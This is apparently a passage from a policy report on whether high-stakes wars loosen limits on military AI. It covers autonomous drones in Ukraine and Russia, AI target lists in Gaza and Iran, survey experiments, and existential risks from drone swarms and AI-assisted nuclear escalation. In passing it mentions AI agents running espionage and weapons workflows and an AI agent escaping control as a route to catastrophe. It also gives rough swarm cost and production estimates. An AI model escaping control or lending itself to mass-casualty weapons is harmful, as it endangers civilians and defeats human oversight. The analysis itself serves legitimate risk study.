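In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claimed that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces switched ten drones to a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The drones cut their communications, searched for targets using onboard AI, and struck without human approval.

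The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. Some writers omit that caveat. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), for example, states as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants. Kokhanovskyy had a commercial reason to boast about the technology, but the claim also embarrasses the government, which says it fields no such weapon.

If the claim is true, Ukraine had a weapon that could hunt for targets without pilots while it was short of soldiers and fighting for its survival, yet no one has reported that its use became routine. That might reflect restraint, but Kokhanovskyy also said that his team knew "everything will be dead" in the area they selected, and a weapon like that is of little use where friendly troops or civilians might be nearby.

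Ukraine has since tested another autonomous drone in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described it in an interview reported in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. The drone has no radio connection to a pilot and chooses its own targets. Ukraine has used it in strikes but has not mass-produced it. The official policy of keeping a human in the loop therefore allows at least some combat tests without one.

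### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on 6 July 2026, when a small Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

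The drones used in these attacks had cameras but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. That rules out a remote pilot, but a simple drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The evidence for autonomous targeting comes from the Nvidia computer inside. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from reporters' photographs that the computers were its own, but those photographs showed the wreckage of two other drones, and only the Ukrainian side has described the code.

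A researcher at CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. Investigators found that people chose the petrol station at Zaporizhzhia, the drone probably selected a tank, and the three victims died because it crashed on the way. The claim in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that Russian drones are deciding which humans to kill overstates these findings. Anti-ship missiles have for decades flown to an area and picked out a ship, but a computer costing a few hundred dollars can now do something similar in a city.

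The price also makes the technology hard to withhold. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers do. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones on the city since May, aiming at petrol stations and military recruitment centres.

### Target lists in Gaza

The AI systems that attracted attention in Gaza helped choose targets but did not fire weapons. The Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, and the Israeli military publicly credited it with producing targets quickly. Lavender marked people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that, according to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians.

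The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave sweeping approval for the use of Lavender's lists after a sample check found the system about 90% accurate. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A 10% error rate would have left about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

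There is better evidence that the Israeli military raised the number of civilians a strike could endanger. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that, within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military issued an order letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and only rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful, and a senior officer said commanders had believed Israel's existence was in danger.

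This is the clearest case of a limit loosening as perceived stakes rose. The limit had nothing to do with AI, though, and also applied to targets that people had found. AI mattered because it kept up the supply of targets, and a looser limit does more harm when an army has thousands of names to apply it to. Commanders' fear can't fully explain the change, because the rules stayed far looser than before the war long after Israel had secured its border, even though the army tightened them somewhat in November 2023. Anger probably played a part, and Hamas could not reply in kind.

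A person who approves a machine's suggestion in 20 seconds is formally in the loop, but Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross told Gault that people tend to trust such systems, especially when they are tired, stressed and rushed. The same worry applies to Ukraine, where people are supposed to validate the enemy assets that its Avengers system identifies. The system can identify up to 12,000 a week, according to the Cipher Brief, or one every 50 seconds on average.

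### The American campaign against Iran

The Financial Times reported that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in Iran. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence so that staff can find and rank targets on one screen. American newspapers reported in March 2026 that it also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, while the company was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. None of these reports described Maven or Claude launching a weapon.

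Small Wars Journal says that under current American concepts a person keeps authority over the final decision to attack. That policy doesn't show what tired officers did in the first four weeks, when the average rate was one target every four minutes. Nobody has published review times for Iran like those reported for Gaza.

On the first day of the war, 28 February, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed well over 100 people, most of them children. According to American press reports, a preliminary military inquiry concluded that the United States was probably responsible and pointed to outdated intelligence, since the building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base.

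No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. Maven could have recommended it as a target based on the old record, or the campaign could have moved too fast for anyone to check the record. But the same record could just as easily have misled planners working without AI. NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of a similar error, with no AI involved.

### Britain and NATO

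Governments at peace are also reconsidering human control. In late May 2026 Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop. But he said armies must be able to remove the human when required, because "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. In December 2025 a senior British military official had warned that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict.

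British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Carns said that his views were consistent with the policy, and they may be, because its wording is vague enough to allow many interpretations. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

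Britain began reviewing its rules on autonomous military systems in February 2026 but has so far not formally loosened them. It is also spending heavily on equipment that looser rules would make more useful. The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* promises £5 billion for drones and nearly £2 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web" to link the armed forces. The Financial Times describes a growing debate across NATO over whether to relax limits on autonomous weapons. Semafor reports that US officials are pushing for fully autonomous weapons, while a senior special operations officer urges care to ensure that AI delivers violence only where troops intend it.

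The British argument resembles the earlier example of two rivals, in which a side that expects the other to deploy does better by deploying too, except that here the expectation is enough even without a war. But the argument only weakly supports copying everything an adversary does. If Russia's autonomous drones crash into walls near petrol stations, Britain gains nothing from drones that do the same. The British army needs autonomy only where a piloted weapon would fail, and that depends much more on Russian jamming than on whether Russia uses its own weapons ethically.

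In May, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility accidentally hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to Western officials, the Latvian military discussed one theory that jamming had confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. The mistake did not cause a crisis between the two countries because Latvia supports Ukraine. If the drones had been Russian, the Latvian government would have had to decide whether to treat the resulting fire as an attack on NATO.

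### Did limits loosen as the stakes rose?

| Case | Stakes for the side using AI | Who chose the final target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | High, but its forces were advancing | Unknown | A UN panel named the weapon but described no autonomous killing |
| Terminal autonomy in Ukraine | Ukraine's survival; less for Russia | A pilot | Strong, since both armies use it widely |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Ukraine's survival | A machine, within a selected area | A developer's claim |
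| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Less than Russia's survival | A machine, at a selected petrol station | Wreckage and code examined by Ukrainians |
| Gaza, from 2023 | National survival, as commanders saw it | Officers, from lists made with AI | Unnamed officers, whom the army disputes |
| Iran, 2026 | Little for the United States | Officers, with help from AI | Press reports and stated policy |

If higher stakes make countries less restrained, Ukraine should have given its weapons more autonomy than the United States did in Iran. It apparently has, since Ukraine has tested drones that choose their own targets in combat, and no one has reported that the United States did so over Iran. But American forces also had less need for such drones. They could use piloted aircraft and long-range missiles against targets that were mostly large or known, and Iran could not jam them as heavily as Russia jams Ukrainian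 drones. The comparison therefore can't show whether Ukraine went further because its stakes were higher or because autonomous weapons were more useful to it.

Russia fits the first view less well. It could abandon the war and survive as a state, though President Putin might lose power. Yet Russia has carried out the best-documented autonomous strike, in a city full of civilians, while Ukraine still officially insists on human control. Both armies face heavy jamming and can buy the same cheap computers.

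The timing is also evidence that the stakes were not the main cause. Ukraine was closest to destruction in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when Russian troops were outside Kyiv. The tests of autonomous drones came in 2024 and 2026, when the front was moving slowly. Ukraine did not have these drones in 2022, so we can't infer whether it would have been willing to use them then. But the later growth of autonomy matches changes in technology and jamming much more closely than changes in the danger to the state.

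A shortage of soldiers is another plausible cause. The Cipher Brief reports that 200,000 Ukrainian troops have deserted, that frontline units have 50–60% of their intended strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible to save soldiers' lives (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). However, soldiers can leave the battlefield and still control the weapons remotely. Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 while operators controlled them from a safe distance, and the ministry plans in the near term to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country. Russia is also testing autonomous drones, even though it has more men.

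Better software helps explain why both armies reached this point at about the same time. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reports that Ukraine now lets manufacturers train their models on photographs and video from the front. A country can collect such data only by fighting, so a long war improves autonomous weapons regardless of the stakes.

These causes are partly linked. A country fighting for survival keeps fighting after losses that would make others settle, so high stakes contribute to both the shortage of soldiers and the long war that improves the software. High stakes can also favour restraint. Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and money, so it may have more reason than Russia to respect limits that European governments care about.

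The evidence suggests that armies relaxed their limits on machine targeting and on civilian deaths for different reasons. Jamming and cheap computers seem to have determined how far armies let machines choose targets. Perceived danger to the state probably had more effect on how many civilians officers were willing to kill, at least in Israel. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. If those incentives come mainly from jamming, a great-power war would strengthen them whether or not either side was desperate, because great powers are better at jamming than regional states.

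None of these weapons put the army that used it at much risk of a catastrophe, so their r in the decision rule is practically zero, as it was for the atomic bomb in 1945. Ukraine's use of $700 drones is therefore poor evidence of whether it, or anyone else, would accept a 5% chance of disaster to avoid defeat.

### Systems that have not appeared

Large swarms that choose their own targets have still not appeared in combat. The claimed test near Chasiv Yar involved only ten drones. The half-dozen drones over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they could not have been coordinating by radio and were probably just flying to the same place.

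The use of AI in command to find targets and plan attacks is well established, but there is no public evidence that any government used it for nuclear warning in these wars. As far as outsiders can tell, no one switched on an automatic system for nuclear retaliation either. Secrecy makes these two statements about nuclear systems less certain than the one about swarms, because swarms would leave wreckage.

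General AI agents have appeared only in supporting roles. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Russian operators are handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Such agents may steal secrets or write drone software, but none is known to have authority to command troops.

Ukraine's plans come closest to changing that. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, wants one system to recommend decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. People would still make the decisions under current policy, but Tsvok told Reuters that AI could eventually become too fast for them, and that their involvement would then slow everything down.

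## What publics and officers say they would accept as stakes rise

In Ukraine, jamming, cheap computers and shortages of soldiers all pushed armies towards autonomy at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the stakes. In survey experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time by giving randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions of the same war and comparing their answers. But respondents are in no danger, and most will never have to decide whether to use military AI.

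### Support for autonomous weapons depends on the question

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when a pollster asks about them without any context. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) found that about 55% of American adults were against them and 26% in favour. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Ipsos 2018) found 22% in favour. Living near an enemy does not reliably make people more willing to use these weapons. In the Ipsos poll, support was highest in India (50%) and Israel (41%), which both have hostile neighbours, but support in Poland, which borders Russia, matched the average.

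The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested whether opposition to autonomous weapons would persist when people were given a reason to support them. In two experiments published in 2016, using a convenience sample of Americans, people were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops.

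Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favoured autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives. He had left out a condition in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed autonomous weapons. Her objection matters more for measuring the public's conscience than for predicting opinion in a war, when a government would be making the case for the weapons every day.

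Public support for military AI can rise if rivals are developing it. In a 2018 survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30% of American internet users thought the United States should develop AI for warfare and 39% thought it should not. If adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favour and 25% against. The undecided share hardly changed (32% and 30%), so most of the net shift must have come from people who had been opposed.

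*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) found that the risk to soldiers did not significantly change support for drone strikes in Italy, Poland and Germany. That makes it doubtful that Horowitz's finding about protecting troops applies everywhere, although the study covered drone strikes in general rather than autonomous weapons.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* The result is slight evidence against the idea that a more serious war changes people's minds, but an aggressive state need not threaten to destroy the respondent's own country.

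### The risk of error

Information about accuracy has a much larger effect. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 about a UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Some respondents read nothing about errors. Others read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, or that the remote-controlled drone was slightly or much more likely to do so.

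Without this information, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers reported the other results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 7% share has odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying these odds by each odds ratio and converting the results back to percentages gives approximate shares for the other groups.

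| What respondents read about errors | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Approximate share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal risk | 2.0 | 13% |
| Remote-controlled drone slightly riskier | 10.2 | 61% |
| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | 1.2 (not significant) | 66% |

A small advantage in accuracy turned overwhelming opposition into majority support, with no change in the stakes. People seem to have assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But about a third of respondents still rejected the autonomous drone when it was much safer, and those who thought the risks were equal also tended to prefer a human pilot.

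Moral objections could explain some of the remaining opposition. A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the same people about human dignity, including whether a machine that executed prisoners would violate it. They found only limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed to autonomous drones. Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths had no significant effect. In another survey, however, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal responsibility for an autonomous drone.

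Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that how stable people's attitudes are depends on moral conviction and on whether they object to the weapons themselves or to their results. Someone who expects an autonomous drone to kill the wrong people may change their mind after seeing good test results, but those results don't address the objection that no machine should decide to kill. People who object only to the results could therefore come to accept the weapons quickly during a war, particularly if the government controls information about errors.

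### What American officers trust

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, members of the armed forces opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied more senior officers, who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the army used in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, such as the system's accuracy and the number of civilians killed, and asked how much the officers trusted it. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), these were some of the changes:

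- Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with partial human control.
- The highest level of accuracy raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate accuracy.
- International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation.
- A high contribution to the mission raised it by 0.05 compared with a medium one.
- The highest civilian death toll lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest.

Military success could therefore make up for only a small part of the trust lost through civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, above the midpoint, so the officers preferred some human control but did not reject full autonomy.

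It made no significant difference whether China, Russia or an American ally also had the technology. This does not necessarily contradict Horowitz's finding, because the questions were different. An officer may think the United States needs a system because China has one, yet trust it less because China may also know how to defeat it. One of Lushenko's respondents raised this concern.

These officers were imagining a great-power war and still wanted precision, oversight and few civilian deaths. This is some evidence that the size of a war alone does not override such concerns. But no officer read about a small war for comparison, and none was told that the United States was about to lose. Lushenko also acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

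### People who fear AI and support its military use

Contrary to their expectation, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people who considered AI dangerous were more supportive of its military use. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention, on a scale from 1 to 7.

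Support for military AI was 0.10 points higher for each additional point of perceived AI risk, after accounting for other attitudes, and 0.45 points higher for each additional point of perceived benefit. The full range of perceived risk corresponds to a difference of only 0.6 points in support.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may support military AI because they fear it and expect other countries to develop it anyway. In the scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues, the leaders who accept a 10% risk of human extinction to avoid defeat reason similarly. But people may also rate the risks highly because they think AI is important, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Its questions about risk also covered unemployment and the manipulation of voters, and someone who worries about losing a job to AI would not necessarily accept a risk of human extinction.

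Another result counts against the explanation based on fear of rivals. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were slightly more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected more support from people who saw the world as disorderly. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, support was higher among people who distrusted Russia more, but only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. The survey included no country fighting a war for its survival, such as Ukraine.

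### Nuclear weapons as a comparison

Experiments on nuclear weapons come closer to the choice a government might face with a dangerous AI system. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack had only a 45% chance, about 51% did. More respondents said they would approve of a nuclear attack that the president had already ordered than said they preferred one beforehand.

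For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans in 2015 about a hypothetical war in which an American invasion of Iran had stalled. Continuing the invasion would kill an estimated 20,000 more American soldiers, while a nuclear attack on the city of Mashhad would kill 100,000 civilians and might shock Iran into surrender. About 56% preferred the nuclear attack. When it would kill two million people, about 48% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Support was about 67% when conventional bombs would kill the 100,000 civilians, so the aversion to nuclear weapons as such was fairly small.

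Iran could not have conquered the United States in this scenario, yet half the respondents accepted one of the worst things a government could do. If leaders felt the same way, so many would already be willing in a regional war that higher stakes could not make them much more willing. This supports the view that a wider war adds little, at least for a weapon that endangers only the enemy.

Later experiments produced mixed results. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that many people in Britain, France and Israel were also willing to use nuclear weapons. But Koch and Wells (2021) found that support fell when people read vivid descriptions of what a nuclear attack does to its victims. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated the version of the experiment with conventional bombs and found less support when the survey prompted people to think about the ethics and law of attacking civilians.

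In January 2023, Allison, Herzog and Sukin had 1,046 American adults compare conventional, nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster and cyber attacks for *Too Brutal for War*. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that people preferred attacks that killed fewer civilians, even when these were less likely to succeed. They also disliked some weapons more than others when deaths and effectiveness were the same. The disagreement with the earlier studies may be partly due to the options people were given, because it is easier to spare civilians when choosing between two attacks than when the alternative is the deaths of 20,000 American soldiers.

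### An experiment on stakes

None of these experiments compares a limited war with a war for national survival while keeping everything else the same. They vary the enemy, the weapon's accuracy, the number of deaths or the chance of success. These factors correspond mostly to the advantage d in the decision rule rather than to L, how bad defeat would be.

A better test would describe one war in two ways. In the limited version, defeat means giving up a distant island. In the survival version, defeat means the enemy occupies the country and abolishes its government. In both, the country could use an AI system that raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points but might escape control and cause a global catastrophe. Half the respondents given each version would read that the war was evenly balanced, and the other half that their country had only a 10% chance of winning without the system.

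With the invented figures used earlier, the highest acceptable risk under the decision rule is about 0.1% in the limited war and between 6% and 9% in the war for survival.

People are bad at comparing small probabilities, so asking for the highest risk they would accept might produce meaningless answers. A better survey would give each group a fixed risk, such as 0.01%, 3% or 20%, and ask whether they would use the system. If higher stakes make people less cautious, the groups given 3% should accept the system much more often in a war for survival than in a lower-stakes war. If they refuse in both wars, they remain cautious despite the higher stakes, and if they accept in both, the stakes make little difference. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 20% to 30%.

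The experiment should also vary whether the enemy is a great power, separately from the consequences of defeat. Otherwise it would repeat the common mistake of assuming that a larger war has higher stakes for everyone.

### Whether public opinion would restrain a government

Peacetime answers may understate what people would accept in a war. In August 1945, just after the atomic bombings, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of them. In 2015, only 56% told the Pew Research Center the bombings had been justified. The 1945 respondents had lived through nearly four years of war, and most answered before they knew it was over. But the nuclear taboo also developed between the two polls, so wartime feeling cannot explain the whole difference.

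Leaders pay some attention to public opinion. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) ran experiments with current and former members of Israel's parliament, who were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it. Public opinion can therefore push a government towards war as well as restrain it. A leader who expects to be executed after a defeat has much more to fear from losing the war than from public disapproval.

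*What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative article from the team that wrote *Too Brutal for War*, argues that norms make a weapon politically harder to use because leaders must defend its use as necessary or exceptional. That could matter a lot in a small war that the public barely cares about. In a war for survival, leaders can easily claim necessity, and Horowitz's experiments suggest that many people would accept the claim. A government that needs its allies' support may still hesitate, since American voters' approval, for example, would not ensure that Germany or Japan kept helping.

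The public also has to know what its army is doing. People may see the wreckage of a drone or the bodies of its victims, but not the permissions given to an AI agent on a secret network. Even with full information, they might not object to the most dangerous uses. In all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, people were least willing to accept a machine that killed without human intervention and more willing to accept AI that suggested targets or attack options. Yet Maas and colleagues think combining AI with nuclear weapons is more dangerous than autonomous weapons, and a person could still make the final decision in such a combination.

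## Whether the systems a great war would bring out could cause an existential catastrophe

The earlier calculations gave every deployment the same invented 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, though some systems are far more dangerous than others. A better estimate has to consider separately each way a system could cause one: mass killing by drones, a nuclear war that AI helped to start, or an AI agent that escapes control. War could also affect the risk indirectly by changing how companies and governments develop AI.

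### Massed autonomous weapons

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, has argued that an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, consider the case strong. They also cite the physicist Anthony Aguirre's point that swarms would be safer to transport and harder to detect than most such weapons.

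Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also report Aguirre's estimate of what a swarm attack would cost. He assumed that a small armed drone costs $100 to buy and another $100 to deliver, and that half of the drones succeed. An attack that causes 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. By comparison, a Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million.

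The table extends this calculation to larger attacks and counts every casualty as a death. The higher price, $400, is roughly that of the cheapest attack drones in Ukraine. The last column assumes that factories make 9.6 million drones a year, the number of consumer drones forecasters expected the world to buy in 2030.

| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $400 each | Time to build them |
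|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | $160 million | 8 days |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion | 2.5 months |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 16.4 billion | $3.3 trillion | $13 trillion | 1,700 years |

Kallenborn thought a swarm could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which together killed at least 214,000 people, but less than most larger nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could produce enough drones for a global catastrophe, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The armies in Ukraine now launch thousands of drones a day. The forecast probably concerned larger aircraft, and people still pilot most of the drones in Ukraine, but limited production is no longer a convincing reason to rule out a million deaths. Aguirre's success rate is easier to doubt.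 If only one drone in twenty reached its target and killed one person, a million deaths would require 20 million drones.

Production is a larger obstacle than price to killing everyone with armed drones. Even at $3.3 trillion, the drones would cost only somewhat more than the world's governments spend on their armed forces in a year. But if factories made these drones as fast as they make smartphones, well over a billion a year, they would still need more than a decade to make enough.

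Much smaller drones might remove this obstacle. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. At 16 cubic centimetres each, 8.2 billion drones would fill about 131,000 cubic metres. But Maas and colleagues doubt that drones this small could do much more than reconnaissance, because they have so little room for batteries, computers and explosives.

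The drones would also have to reach their victims. A drone with a range of five kilometres can cover about 79 square kilometres from its launch point. Covering all the land outside Antarctica would take about 1.7 million launch points, or 170,000 if nine tenths of the land were empty. Many people would still be indoors, underground or at sea.

A great-power war would increase drone production, since governments could convert car and telephone factories to make them. In 2020 the US Navy was discussing attacks by up to a million drones. But the enemy would be building jammers and interceptors at the same time. Alexey Turchin, who has written about whether drones could wipe out humanity, thought that swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only under narrow conditions. Drones would have to become extremely cheap, perhaps less than $1 each, defences would have to lag behind, and armed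 forces would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon before more advanced AI arrived. Even then he did not expect extinction, though swarms used in a world war might contribute to the collapse of civilisation.

People with no defences would be in the most danger. Maas and colleagues want more research on the use of autonomous weapons for genocide and internal repression. A government could carry out either without fighting another great power.

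A swarm could also malfunction. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably in the field. Battery life limits the harm from small drones, because a swarm that does not respond to commands soon runs out of power unless somebody recharges it. Drones that released a chemical agent or a pathogen could do more damage, but a contagious pathogen could cause a pandemic without a swarm to spread it.

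### How AI could lead to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. The last column of the table adds what a great-power war would probably change.

| Where AI comes in | What could go wrong | What a great-power war would change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | A machine launches, or draws up a target list that nobody checks | Leaders fear losing contact with their forces |
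| Pressure on people | Leaders rush because they think the enemy's AI is faster | The enemy really is attacking their forces |
| Surrounding systems | A fault in a power grid or an intelligence computer spreads to nuclear command | Attacks on such systems become routine |
| Information | A forgery convinces leaders that an attack has begun | Real attacks make a false one easier to believe |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | Leaders mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike | Both sides are already breaking into military networks |
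| The balance of forces | One side can find the other's submarines, or the other fears that it can | Drones hunt submarines every day |

Most of the ways military AI could lead to nuclear war do not require a government to give a machine any authority over nuclear weapons. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network to disrupt conventional missile units, and the same network carries orders for nuclear ones. Chinese officers who discover the intrusion cannot easily tell whether it is meant to delay a Chinese conventional attack or to prevent Chinese retaliation for an American nuclear strike. If they believe it is meant to prevent retaliation, they have a reason to launch their nuclear missiles while they still can.

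A third country could also exploit the confusion. Maas and colleagues use the term *catalytic escalation* for a third party triggering a nuclear war between two states, for instance by tampering with one side's warning systems. A regional state losing a war and wanting its patron to join would have a motive to forge evidence of an attack, even if it did not want a nuclear war.

Better surveillance could make a first strike look rational. Cheap underwater drones might find the submarines that let a country check a warning of attack before retaliating. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent enemy. He may be right about the technology, but a government that wrongly feared losing its submarines could still launch early.

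Whittlestone and Clarke compare automated escalation with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices over about 36 minutes. Share prices recovered quickly, but no authority can suspend a war between great powers the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

### Whether nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe

American planners expected nuclear war to kill enormous numbers of people long before anyone worried about its effect on the climate. A 1955 plan would have killed an estimated 60 million people in the Soviet Union. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on later plans, recalled projections that an American first strike would cause up to 600 million casualties worldwide, about a fifth of everyone alive at the time.

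In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues publicised the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues later calculated that 100 bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas would produce enough smoke to cripple farming around the world. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests would fall by 20–40% in the first five years, and that as many as two billion people would be at risk of starvation.

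Other researchers doubt these models. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale exchange with today's arsenals, but much more likely if the arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. The amount of smoke depends on how much of each city burns and how high the soot rises, which nobody can test by experiment.

Even a severe nuclear winter might not be an existential catastrophe. If it killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people, 820,000 would survive, and some analysts think humanity could survive such losses. Others reply that the survivors might die out slowly or build a much worse society. The optimists seem to have the better argument about extinction, since the survivors would be scattered, and places such as New Zealand are far from likely targets and produce more food than their people eat. Their case for a full recovery is weaker, because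 no industrial civilisation has had to rebuild from so few people.

The formula counts only the risk that AI adds. Suppose AI raises the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 13%, and one nuclear war in a hundred is an existential catastrophe (both figures are invented). The deployment then carries a risk of

0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000, far less than the 1% used so far. To reach 1%, AI would have to add 20 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, and one nuclear war in twenty would have to be an existential catastrophe.

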